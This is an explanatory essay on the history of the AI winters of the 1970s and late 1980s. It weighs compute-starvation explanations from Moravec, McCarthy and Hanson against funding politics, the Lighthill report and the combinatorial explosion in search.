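# Why AI winters occurred while computer hardware kept improving exponentially

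## Two downturns during decades of faster computers

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) falls sharply and interest in it declines. Histories of the field usually count two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from 1987 into the 1990s. The price of computation fell exponentially throughout these decades, so at the start of each downturn a laboratory could buy far more computing power for the same money than it could during the preceding boom. Early computers were weak, and this is a familiar explanation for AI's early failures, but it is not obvious how a shortage of computing power that shrank every year could produce two slumps with a boom between them.

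The term "AI winter" dates from that boom. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" by describing a worst case for the next five years, in which the big government programmes collapse, every start-up fails, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists then feared would follow an atomic war. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts this in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, and thinks that by the end of the decade events were matching McDermott's worst case. The downturn of the 1970s was called an AI winter only in retrospect.

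Each downturn followed a period of generous funding. In the 1960s the main American funder was ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which became DARPA in the early 1970s. According to Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, it reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford without competitive review or promised deliverables. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research with no direct military use, and the Lighthill report attacked AI research in Britain. Haigh doubts that what followed was a winter at all outside a few elite laboratories. DARPA came back in 1983 with a large programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, while start-ups sold expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the initiative's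 flagship, a self-driving land vehicle. Mentions of AI in English-language books fell steeply in the 1990s and by 2010 were below a third of their peak.

### What Moore's law implies

People usually describe the improvement in hardware with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and projected a faster rate, with the number of components on a chip doubling every twelve months and reaching 65,000 by 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

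Ten years later the doubling had held up, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its sources to see whether it could last. Since 1959 chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these accounted for a factor of 640 out of a total of some 65,000. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, mostly from wasting less of the chip's surface on wiring and insulation. Moore thought design could contribute perhaps another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Intel's *Press Kit* now also gives a doubling every two years, and adds that cost barely rises.

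If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years at a similar cost, it doubles six and a half times in the thirteen years from 1974 to 1987. A 1987 chip would then have about 90 times (2^6.5) as many transistors as a 1974 chip.

The price of computing power is a more direct measure of progress in useful calculation than transistor counts. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist Nordhaus, estimated the inflation-adjusted price of a standard unit of computing power on machines from the nineteenth century to 2006. It found rapid progress in nearly the whole period after 1945, except in the 1970s, when improvement slowed to "only 22 percent per year!" This is a continuous growth rate, equivalent to doubling roughly every three years. Progress then accelerated from about 1985. The price of computing power on a typical machine fell about twelvefold from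 the 1970s to the 1980s and more than two-thousandfold from the 1980s to the 1990s.

*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, gives a doubling time of two years up to the 1970s and eighteen months in the 1980s. Over the thirteen years from 1974, that compounds to about 200-fold, while the rate Nordhaus found between machines of the 1970s and the 1980s gives about 40-fold. The figure of 90 falls between these estimates, and the argument holds for all three. Growth was slower in the 1970s, but even at 22 percent a year, power per dollar nearly quadrupled between 1974 and 1980. The second winter came just after hardware had sped up, so a slowdown cannot have caused both winters.

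### Moravec's case for raw power

During the first AI winter, Moravec (1976) made the strongest contemporary case that a lack of computing power was holding AI back. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, he compared the PDP-10, then the standard AI computer, with the human nervous system and concluded by two methods that the machine fell short by a factor of about a million.

One of Moravec's estimates started from vision. Nerve cells near the retina perform simple operations on an image, such as picking out edges, and biologists understood these layers fairly well. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated its signal as a million-pixel picture. He judged the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells needed for one simple operation, and he took the eye to handle ten images a second, which implies 10,000 operations a second, each on a whole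 picture. A PDP-10 running carefully hand-written code needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so matching that rate would take at least 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec reduced this by a factor of about ten, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and estimated that about 100,000 PDP-10s could match human vision.

The other estimate covered the whole brain. Moravec measured computing power by the number of different states a system can move into per second, expressed in bits. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, and got 40 trillion bits per second. For the PDP-10 he got at most 10 million. The ratio is about four million, but he considered a million close enough at this level of precision. He admitted that the assumptions were "not unassailable", and that much of the gap arose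 because a general-purpose computer gives up efficiency for flexibility. The PDP-10 figure, however, was for a machine running at full speed for one person. Time-sharing and a slow programming language could leave each user with a thousandth of that.

Moravec's comparison with aircraft explains why he thought the gap mattered so much. Birds and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but he wrote that without a high enough ratio of power to weight it was "heartbreakingly difficult", as Samuel Langley had found with his steam-powered aircraft. With enough power, even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can work out the finer points of lift and turbulence later, on planes that already fly. He thought AI researchers were in Langley's position, searching for methods that needed little computing power and might not exist, when a faster machine would have let them try more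 demanding ones.

He later narrowed the claim slightly. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay for general readers revised in 1978, Moravec (1976) wrote that computers were "a hundred thousand to a million times too slow" only for the things humans are specially wired to do, such as seeing and hearing. This excluded symbolic algebra, which programs already did better than most people.

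Moravec estimated that computers had become ten times better every five years since the early days of AI, yet the results had been "embarrassingly sparse". He attributed this to the gap between the computing power available and what AI needed, which he expected a million-dollar system to close in about ten years. That would have been around 1986, just before the second winter. He brought up funding only once, to say he suspected that his colleagues kept quiet about the shortage of computing power because admitting it might make AI look impractical and cost them their funding. His paper therefore explains why the research was hard, but not why funders withdrew in particular years.

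### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, wrote a page of objections within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the increase Moravec wanted. He also believed that the computers of 1976, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

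McCarthy's sharpest objection used Moravec's own numbers. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but too slow to run. McCarthy called this "simply false". If a thousand simple operations of 160 seconds each are enough to analyse a picture, a PDP-10 can fully process one in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. A newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If the method existed, McCarthy argued, Moravec could demonstrate it on a single photograph by letting the machine run over a weekend.

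A correct program still produces the right answer on a slow computer, just later. If nobody can produce the right answer even with days of waiting, something other than speed is missing. Moravec's paper, which also notes that a million-pixel image strained the machine's storage, begins to answer this objection. Researchers find the right program by trying many wrong ones, and they run an experiment far less often when it takes two days instead of a second. On this view, speed matters mainly because it determines how fast people can learn what works. That seems right, but it makes computing power a help in finding ideas, which is close to what McCarthy had conceded.

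Neither Moravec nor McCarthy changed his view much. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled McCarthy's joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* (2007), McCarthy still held that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

### The objection from timing

The dates of the winters pose a problem regardless of who was right about intelligence. The table starts with Moravec's estimate of a millionfold shortfall in computing power in 1976 and extends it backward and forward, with computing power doubling every two years. The figures illustrate the trend and apply only if AI researchers bought computers that kept up with it.

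| Year | Funding for AI | Computing power per dollar (1974 = 1) | Shortfall at a constant price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | ARPA money plentiful | 0.04 | 45 million |
| 1974 | First winter begins | 1 | 2 million |
| 1982 | Boom building; DARPA returns the next year | 16 | 125,000 |
| 1987 | Second winter begins | 91 | 22,000 |

A shortage of computing power cannot by itself explain when AI funding fell, because the shortage was always present and always easing. Computers were more powerful in 1974 than in 1965, and in 1987 than in 1982, yet AI gained funding in the earlier year of each pair and lost it in the later one. If funding had depended only on the shortage, and a smaller shortage never made funders less willing to pay, AI should have been at least as easy to fund in the later years.

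Even if this objection is right, computers may have been far too slow for what AI researchers had promised, and better machines might have prevented the winters. Slow hardware could have been a necessary condition for the winters without explaining when they began. McCarthy's diagnosis does not explain the timing either. If the field lacked fundamental ideas from the 1950s to the 1990s, that lack does not explain why the winters began in 1974 and 1987.

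### Three ways to answer it

A lack of computing power could still explain the downturns if the faster hardware never reached AI programs. The exponential trend describes the machines on sale, but a laboratory may keep an old machine for years, share it among dozens of users, or use the extra speed to run a more convenient programming language. Moravec complained in the 1978 essay that AI research had settled for weaker computers than it had to, at a time when the largest scientific machines ran about 100 times as fast as the PDP-10. He later recalled that AI machines stayed near one million instructions per second for decades. If this explanation is right, the speed available to AI programs should have been roughly flat up to each downturn, and projects that did get much faster machines should have done noticeably better and kept their funding. A research programme that bought much faster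 machines and still failed would be evidence against it.

Another possible explanation is that the programs did run on faster hardware, but the hardware remained below the level the task required. In Moravec's aircraft analogy, an engine with half the necessary power produces no flight, and doubling the power of a much weaker engine may still not be enough. Similarly, if the task needed a million-fold gain in computing power, a 90-fold gain would change little that a funder could see. This explanation predicts that results will stay flat for long periods while machines get faster, then improve rather suddenly when old methods run on new hardware. It is easy to abuse, because after any success someone can claim that the threshold lay just below the computing power used. It is therefore convincing only if the required level is estimated from evidence other than the success itself. Even a real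 threshold would not explain when funding was cut without some account of how long funders were prepared to wait.

The remaining explanation is that money and expectations, rather than technical capability, determined when the downturns came. Funders compare results with what they were promised, and they also respond to laws, budgets and rivals that have little to do with AI. Haigh points out that early AI relied on a few sponsors, needed expensive computers and had little to sell, so its health depended on persuading those sponsors that spectacular success was near. If this explanation is right, cuts should come soon after a critical report, a change in the law or a missed promise, regardless of hardware progress at the time. They should also hit work that was making measurable progress. Evidence that funding closely tracked technical results, with successful projects spared, would count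 against this explanation.

These answers can be combined, and different ones may hold for the two winters. Telling them apart requires cases with records of the hardware, the results and the money. At least six cases qualify: the British cuts of 1973, DARPA's speech recognition programme, the collapse of the market for specialised AI workstations and expert systems, the American and Japanese government programmes of the 1980s, computer chess, and neural networks. Testing any of the predictions above against these cases requires knowing which computers AI researchers actually used.

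## The computers AI researchers actually used, 1960 to 2010

Moravec argues that AI progressed slowly because its programs never ran on the faster machines. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second). As computers improved, AI laboratories bought cheaper machines of about the same speed. The table combines his list of machines with the prices for each period from *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998).

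| Period | Machine | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars, up to $10 million for the largest | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX minicomputer | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec attributed the falling prices to funding. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. The early programs disappointed their sponsors, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 the American government kept funding AI moderately in case it suddenly succeeded. Support for military research fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and the laboratories kept their ageing PDP-10s for most of the 1970s. Stanford acquired a 1.5 MIPS model, the KL-10, only because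 the manufacturer donated it. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but more research groups were competing for it. Once an adequate computer cost a few thousand dollars, laboratories had little reason to buy anything cheaper, and further improvements went into speed. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI's Sudden Boil*, their computers' power doubled every year from 1990 and reached 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

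A former employee of the group behind MACSYMA, an algebra program developed at MIT, remembers the period similarly in a comment on The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023). He says that computers got cheaper but no faster in the ten years between the KL-10 and the Motorola 68020, the processor in the Sun-3. He considers 1 MIPS a gross overestimate for the VAX, and says that workstations returned to KL-10 speeds for Lisp, the main programming language of American AI, only with the 68020. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that some researchers moved to slower machines in the early 1980s, just as funding for AI was recovering.

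Faster computers did exist. Wikipedia's *Millions of instructions per second* lists the CDC 6600, a supercomputer, at 10 MIPS in 1965. Other academic fields also had inadequate machines. A National Academies report from around the start of the 1980s recommended bringing computing facilities at more universities up to the standard of industry.

### Checking the plateau

If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about 33,000-fold (2^15) in thirty years. Moravec's hundred-thousandfold increase implies doubling every 22 months. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) found average growth of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, which would compound to about 500,000-fold over thirty years. That average is probably too high for 1960 to 1990, because it includes the rapid progress of the 1940s and 1990s.

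The computers AI researchers used could have stayed at the same speed only if their price fell as fast as computing power per dollar rose. But on Carnegie Mellon's figures, the price of an AI computer fell only about a thousandfold, from the equivalent of millions of dollars in 1960 to a few thousand in 1990. If power per dollar doubled every two years, this leaves a factor of 33 unexplained, or a factor of 100 on Moravec's own estimate. If AI researchers had a 1 MIPS machine in 1960, the money they spent per machine in 1990 should have bought at least 30 MIPS.

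Part of the discrepancy comes from the starting point. The chart accompanying Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, shows AI computers rising from 0.1 to 1 MIPS around 1960. A 33-fold gain from 0.1 MIPS gives about 3 MIPS in 1990. The end of the plateau is also doubtful, since Moravec wrote elsewhere in the paper that widely available computers had reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s. His "1 MIPS" is therefore best read as accurate only to within a factor of ten, and the yearly doubling probably began somewhat before 1990.

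The figures agree much better for the years between the two winters. A PDP-10 cost about $1 million in the 1970s, and a Sun-3 of similar speed cost about $10,000 in the late 1980s, a hundredfold drop. Doubling every two years from 1974 to 1987 gives about a ninetyfold improvement. Nearly all the improvement in hardware over this period, which matters most for the timing objection, could therefore have gone into making machines cheaper rather than faster.

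Even so, a machine's speed is a poor measure of how much computing a researcher could do. Dozens of people might share a PDP-10, while a workstation typically had one user. If thirty people had shared a 1 MIPS machine equally, each would have had thirty times as much computing power after moving to a personal machine of the same speed, and could have left it running overnight. The field as a whole also gained, because the same budget buys a hundred times as many machines when the price of each falls a hundredfold. An individual program might therefore run no faster in 1987 than in 1974, even though AI researchers together had far more computing power.

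Moravec attributed the plateau to both falling funds and growing numbers of researchers. Falling funds, which force laboratories to accept slower machines than they want, fit the 1970s. By Moravec's account, growing numbers mostly explain the early 1980s. A field that spreads a growing budget over many more people has chosen, or at least been allowed to choose, more researchers over faster programs. A lack of money for AI as a whole therefore cannot explain why machines were still slow just before the second winter.

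### The exchange with Robin Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned the significance of the plateau, asking in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* whether progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the best computer available to any AI researcher. If the median matters, funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If the best machine matters, a list of typical machines is the wrong evidence, and Moravec needed to establish how fast the best ones were between 1960 and 1990.

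Moravec replied that AI never had enough money for a supercomputer. He said that the few millions spent on AI computing over decades, if pooled, would not have bought a serious one, let alone paid for its upkeep, and that most supercomputers went to nuclear weapons laboratories and codebreakers. A minor reason was that McCarthy and others did not think AI needed such machines and passed this attitude on to their students. *Power and Presence* describes AI researchers using $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, so "never" is too strong, but the reply is more plausible for the following two decades. Attempts to build cheap special-purpose machines for robot vision did not help much, because they took about five years to become usable and ordinary computers had caught up by then. In 1992 Moravec got only about 40 MIPS out of a Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors,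 when his desktop workstation already provided 20.

Moravec calculated that confiscating the equipment of 99 percent of AI sites and giving it to the remaining 1 percent would have increased computing power per researcher a hundredfold. He equated this with about seven years of progress, but thought the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that the trade was still worthwhile on Moravec's logic, because 1 percent of the researchers sharing the remaining 10 percent of the money would each have ten times as much as before.

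Seven years is also an underestimate for this period. A hundredfold gain takes about seven years when speed doubles every year, as it did in the 1990s, but about thirteen when it doubles every two years. Pooling in 1974 could therefore have given a few laboratories roughly the computing power that the same money bought in 1987. This makes the exceptions to the plateau valuable evidence. They include computer chess, where manufacturers lent their best machines for publicity, and less public work in oil exploration and intelligence gathering.

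Moravec then built a small model of the trade-off between people and machines. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation provides 100 MIPS in the first year, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, computing power rises in proportion to spending, and its price halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, which is about twenty doublings, so researchers with ordinary workstations have enough power in year 20. Moravec compared four ways of staffing the field:

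| Researchers | Computing power per researcher | Year in which the hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Ordinary workstation | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times as much | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | 14 |

These multiples come from dividing only the original computer budget among the remaining researchers. Spending the saved salaries on hardware too would nearly double the computing power in the last two cases and bring the date forward by about another year. Yet even dismissing 99 percent of researchers gains only six or seven years, because computing power grows in proportion to spending but exponentially over time. Moravec said he would rather work patiently towards AI around 2020 than campaign for a hugely expensive crash programme that might bring it a few years closer.

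The model gives the year when the hardware is sufficient, but researchers must also have made all the necessary discoveries by then. Moravec did not believe that ten people could make them all. He expected progress to require much trial and error, with many contributions depending on luck, and luck on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model needed estimates of how many trials AI requires, what each costs, and how the rate of successful trials depends on both computers and researchers. He noted that without a penalty for adding people, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

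Hanson's remark raises a problem for any account in which hardware alone sets the pace of AI progress. If only the price of computing power mattered, an AI winter would do no harm, since the price would keep falling while researchers weren't working on AI. Moravec avoided this conclusion by treating people and experiments as necessary too. When Hanson pressed him, he accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he still thought computing power set the pace under the conditions of 1998.

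Hanson also objected that Moravec had chosen atypical fields. Chess, image analysis, speech recognition and handwriting recognition had improved along with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed limited by processor speed. These researchers preferred problems they considered knowledge-limited, meaning that a program's main limit was how much it knew. If they were right, faster machines would not have helped much with the problems most of them worked on.

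Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to capture intelligence from the conscious surface of thought. He said that most human skill is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether the collection of that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec did not answer directly, but a possible answer can be inferred from his paper. At around 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built features. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Faster computers can reduce a shortage of knowledge if programs acquire it by learning, but they help little if people have to write every rule.

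The gains of the 1990s are Moravec's best evidence that speed mattered outside the fields Hanson listed. In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP settled a conjecture in algebra that had been open for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years. McCarthy had argued in 1976 that researchers could demonstrate a correct method by running it on a slow machine over a weekend. EQP shows that this is not always practical, although one case doesn't establish how much of AI needed faster machines.

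### The calculation used to train learning systems

Estimates of the computation used to train machine learning systems show no such plateau. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 milestone systems, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For the 19 systems in the sample from 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the rate of Moore's law. At that rate, it grows about 120,000-fold in thirty years, similar to the growth Moravec gave for computers in general.

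From 2010 to 2022, training compute doubled about every six months, excluding a group of unusually large systems that appeared from 2015. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute started to grow faster around 2010 without a noticeable jump, and the results barely change if the faster trend begins in 2012 instead. Researchers were moving to graphics processors in these years.

The 21-month doubling and the 1 MIPS plateau can both be right because training compute depends on time as well as speed. Epoch AI's *Training cluster size* estimates that training took 720 million operations for a perceptron, an early neural network, in 1960 and 1.5 trillion for a network that read handwritten postcodes in 1989. A machine that performs a million operations a second would complete the first in twelve minutes and the second in about seventeen days. Training compute could therefore have grown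 about two-thousandfold on a machine of constant speed, if researchers were willing to wait and did not have to share it. This is only an illustration, since real machines differed in speed and often needed several instructions for one decimal operation.

The two records also cover different programs. Moravec described the machines of an ordinary AI laboratory. Sevilla and colleagues selected systems that had advanced the state of the art and were also notable in another way, such as having more than a thousand citations or historical interest. They required an explicit learning component, which excludes most of the hand-written symbolic programs that American funders mainly supported before both winters. They counted only the final training run, leaving out the failed experiments that Moravec thought faster computers would have made quicker to run.

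Nineteen systems in almost six decades are too few to show what happened around the winters. The 95 percent interval for the doubling time runs from 17 to 29 months, so growth over thirty years could be anywhere from 5,000-fold to more than two-million-fold. The paper cites no learning system between ADALINE, a simple neural network of 1960, and the Neocognitron, an image-recognition network of 1980. Its straight trend line therefore includes no data from the first winter.

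Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, has a larger table that looks more like Moravec's plateau. No system in it exceeds the 720 million FLOP of the 1960 perceptron until 1987, when NetTalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, used about 28 billion. By 1992 the largest training run in the table, for a backgammon program, had used 18 trillion, about 25,000 times as much as the perceptron. The table is weak evidence for the 1970s because it has an estimate for only one system from 1967 to 1979, and few people were training neural networks then, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with hardware. It gives clearer evidence that training compute in this branch of AI rose sharply just as the second winter began.

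Growth in AI training compute since 2010 shows how much difference money makes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* currently estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent interval: four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Chips have improved far more slowly, with performance per dollar rising by 49 percent a year since 2023. Most of the remaining growth comes from spending, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. Between 1974 and 1987, spending per machine fell, which cancelled most of the improvement in hardware.

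### Did the shortage cause the cuts?

The age of the laboratories' computers cannot explain the funding cut in Moravec's account of the 1970s, because military funding fell first and the laboratories then had to keep their old PDP-10s. In that sequence, slow machines were partly a result of the first winter. They may still have prolonged it, because researchers with old computers find it harder to produce the results that would restore funding.

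Moravec gives hardware a larger role in explaining the years before the cuts. He noted that machine translation and other projects of national interest received huge funding in the 1960s, and argued that even this could not close the gap in computing power. If he is right, more funding would not have produced the promised results in time. But the timing objection still applies, because the same gap existed while sponsors were paying generously.

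The plateau partly answers the timing objection. The programs that sponsors saw in 1974 and 1987 had not become a hundred times faster in the meantime, so the lack of visible progress is less puzzling than Moore's law makes it seem. But machines also stayed near 1 MIPS throughout the boom of the early 1980s, when funders and investors were increasing their support. The speed available to AI programs began to double every year only around 1990, when the second winter was already under way, and that winter continued for several more years.

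## The Lighthill report and the British cuts of 1973

Britain's main funder of university science commissioned a survey of the whole field of AI before reducing its support. The resulting Lighthill report gave the case for the cuts, including a mathematical reason why faster computers would not solve the field's problems. The British case is therefore a good test of the compute-starvation account, the claim that early AI failed mainly because its computers were far too weak.

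### Who asked for the report, and why

The funder was the Science Research Council (SRC), whose chairman, Brian Flowers, requested the report, though some summaries name Parliament instead. The council was receiving more applications for AI research from several disciplines, and Flowers wanted an outsider's opinion. He chose James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, who finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it the next year, with four replies, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

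Lighthill called the survey a "highly personal view". He based it on two months of reading, correspondence and conversation. His papers show that he charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day, according to Agar's historical study *What is science for?* (2020).

Agar also concludes that the SRC gave this apparently independent report a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong and says the council was concerned about costs. At the time, AI researchers in Edinburgh were pressing for an American PDP-10. Haigh goes further, writing in *Communications of the ACM* that the SRC commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain.

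In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill credited his report with creating an atmosphere in which the university could reorganise its AI work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". This fits Haigh's claim, but the letter describes the outcome in hindsight and does not prove what Flowers intended in 1971. If Haigh is right, the council had more or less decided on the cut before anyone assessed the research, and neither slow computers nor poor results would explain its timing.

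### Three categories and a verdict

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A, for "Advanced Automation", covered practical work such as reading printed text, translating languages and proving theorems. Category C, for "Computer-based CNS research", used computers to model the central nervous system and human psychology. Category B, for both "Bridge" and "Building Robots", lay between them. It included machines that coordinated a camera with a mechanical hand, and programs that played games or solved puzzles. Lighthill thought this work was worthwhile mainly for what it could contribute to the other two.

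Lighthill found disappointment everywhere but thought A and C had some respectable achievements. One was DENDRAL, an American program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements and owed its success to detailed chemical knowledge. He judged that B had failed, and that without it there was no single field of AI to support. He expected that over the next 25 years A would merge with engineering and C with psychology and neurobiology, while B would lose prestige and then funding.

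Agar traces this verdict partly to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. That standard puts basic research on intelligence at a disadvantage, however well it is going. Lighthill probably did not devise the three-part scheme himself. Michie had drawn a very similar map for the SRC in the 1960s, with two large areas joined by a bridge marked with a question mark, and Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken it from him, directly or indirectly.

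Lighthill acknowledged that computers were weak, but he did not conclude that AI should wait for better ones. He listed limited computer power among the reasons why robots worked only in tiny artificial worlds, and found it discouraging how much computer time a machine needed to tell a few everyday objects apart. The program he admired most, by Terry Winograd at MIT, held typed conversations about coloured blocks on a table, and a large computer was just powerful enough to run it slowly. But in theorem proving, he wrote, researchers had found the combinatorial explosion "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He expected the same obstacle to block any attempt to extend Winograd's methods to a much wider subject.

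### Why faster computers add so little to a search

The combinatorial explosion is the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must examine as a problem gets larger. If a program is looking for a good sequence of actions and has b choices at every step, it must consider b^d sequences of d steps, so each further step multiplies the work by b.

A computer that is twice as fast examines twice as many sequences in the same time. With b choices per step, looking one step further requires a computer b times as fast, which takes log2(b) doublings of speed. With ten choices per step, that is about 3.3 doublings, or about 6.6 years if speed doubles every two years.

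For example, with ten choices at each step, a program that could examine a million (10^6) sequences in 1974 could look six steps ahead. By 1987 a computer at the same price would be about 90 times as fast and could examine 90 million sequences, just short of the 10^8 needed to look eight steps ahead. Thirteen years of exponential progress would therefore add almost two steps.

In general, if speed doubles every T years, the number of steps a program can look ahead after t years is

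d(t) = d(0) + t / (T × log2(b)).

The hardware improves exponentially, but the depth of the search grows only in a straight line. The number of choices determines how steep the line is:

| Choices per step | Doublings needed for one more step | Years for one more step | Steps gained, 1974 to 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 1.0 |

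These figures overstate the gains during the first winter. At the slower growth that Nordhaus measured for the 1970s, 22 percent a year, computers take over ten years to become fast enough to search one more step with ten choices, and the period from 1974 to 1980 adds little more than half a step. If AI programs stayed on machines of about 1 MIPS, as Moravec reported, they gained nothing unless researchers let them run longer. Running a program for a weekend instead of a minute gives it almost 3,000 times as long, but takes it only about three and a half steps further. Even the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted adds only six steps.

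Lighthill described a slightly different form of the explosion, in which a program has to consider the ways of combining the facts it stores. A hundred facts form about 162,000 different groups of three, and a thousand facts form about 166 million. With ten times as many facts, an exhaustive search for the right group of three therefore takes about a thousand times as long, and computers need ten doublings of speed, or twenty years, to make up the difference. If the program has to consider groups of every size, each additional fact doubles the work.

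### What pruning can save

Programs do not have to examine every possibility. In a two-player game, if a program finds that the opponent's reply to one move would leave it worse off than another move it has already examined, it can reject the first move without examining the opponent's other replies. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as a full search.

Alpha-beta pruning saves the most work when the program examines the best moves first. It then has to consider all b choices at roughly every other step and only one choice at the steps between, so the number of final positions falls from b^d to about b^(d/2). With ten choices at each step, a program that examines a million final positions can look twelve steps ahead instead of six. Gaining those six extra steps from faster hardware alone would take about 40 years of Moore's law. Real programs save less because they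 do not know the best moves in advance.

Pruning also makes later hardware improvements more useful. Searching ten choices per step with pruning takes about as much computation as searching 3.2 without it, so each further step requires 3.3 years of hardware progress instead of 6.6. Progress from 1974 to 1987 therefore adds four steps instead of two, although the number of steps still grows only linearly with time.

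Researchers cut the search further with heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who largely agreed with Lighthill, gave an example in his reply. His rule was that to travel from Cambridge to Edinburgh, one should first go to London. A program with such a rule examines far fewer routes but sometimes misses the best one. Perfect heuristics would leave only one choice to consider at each step and so eliminate the combinatorial explosion, but the program would then rely on its knowledge and hardly search at all.

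Lighthill was disappointed that, in his view, programs succeeded only when people supplied a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem. He thought the intelligence therefore belonged to the programmers. If he was right, the whole field was knowledge-limited.

### NP-completeness

Pruning left open the possibility that a better method would remove the explosion. Two results in theoretical computer science made this look unlikely just as Lighthill was writing. Both concern the difference between exponential and polynomial growth. A method takes polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^3.

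This difference determines how much a faster computer helps. If a problem takes n^3 operations, a computer that is 90 times as fast can handle a problem about four and a half times as large. If the problem takes 2^n operations, it can handle only six or seven more items, whether the original had 20 items or 200.

In 1971 Stephen Cook studied problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. He proved that every such problem can be translated efficiently into one question in logic, whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. A fast method for answering this question would give a fast method for all of them. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 20 other well-known problems had the same property, including colouring a network with a limited number of colours and finding a round trip that visits every point in a network once.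 Such problems are called NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them, and most specialists believe none exists, although nobody has proved it.

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh quotes the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, who recalls that researchers found key problems in planning, learning, reasoning and game playing to be "NP-complete (or worse)". General theorem proving in logic is worse than NP-complete, because no program can always tell when a statement has no proof.

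The theory removed the hope of a general method that would be fast on every case, so progress had to come from methods that worked on only some problems. The theory does not make AI impossible, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and the cases that arise in practice may be much easier. A program can also accept a good answer instead of the best one.

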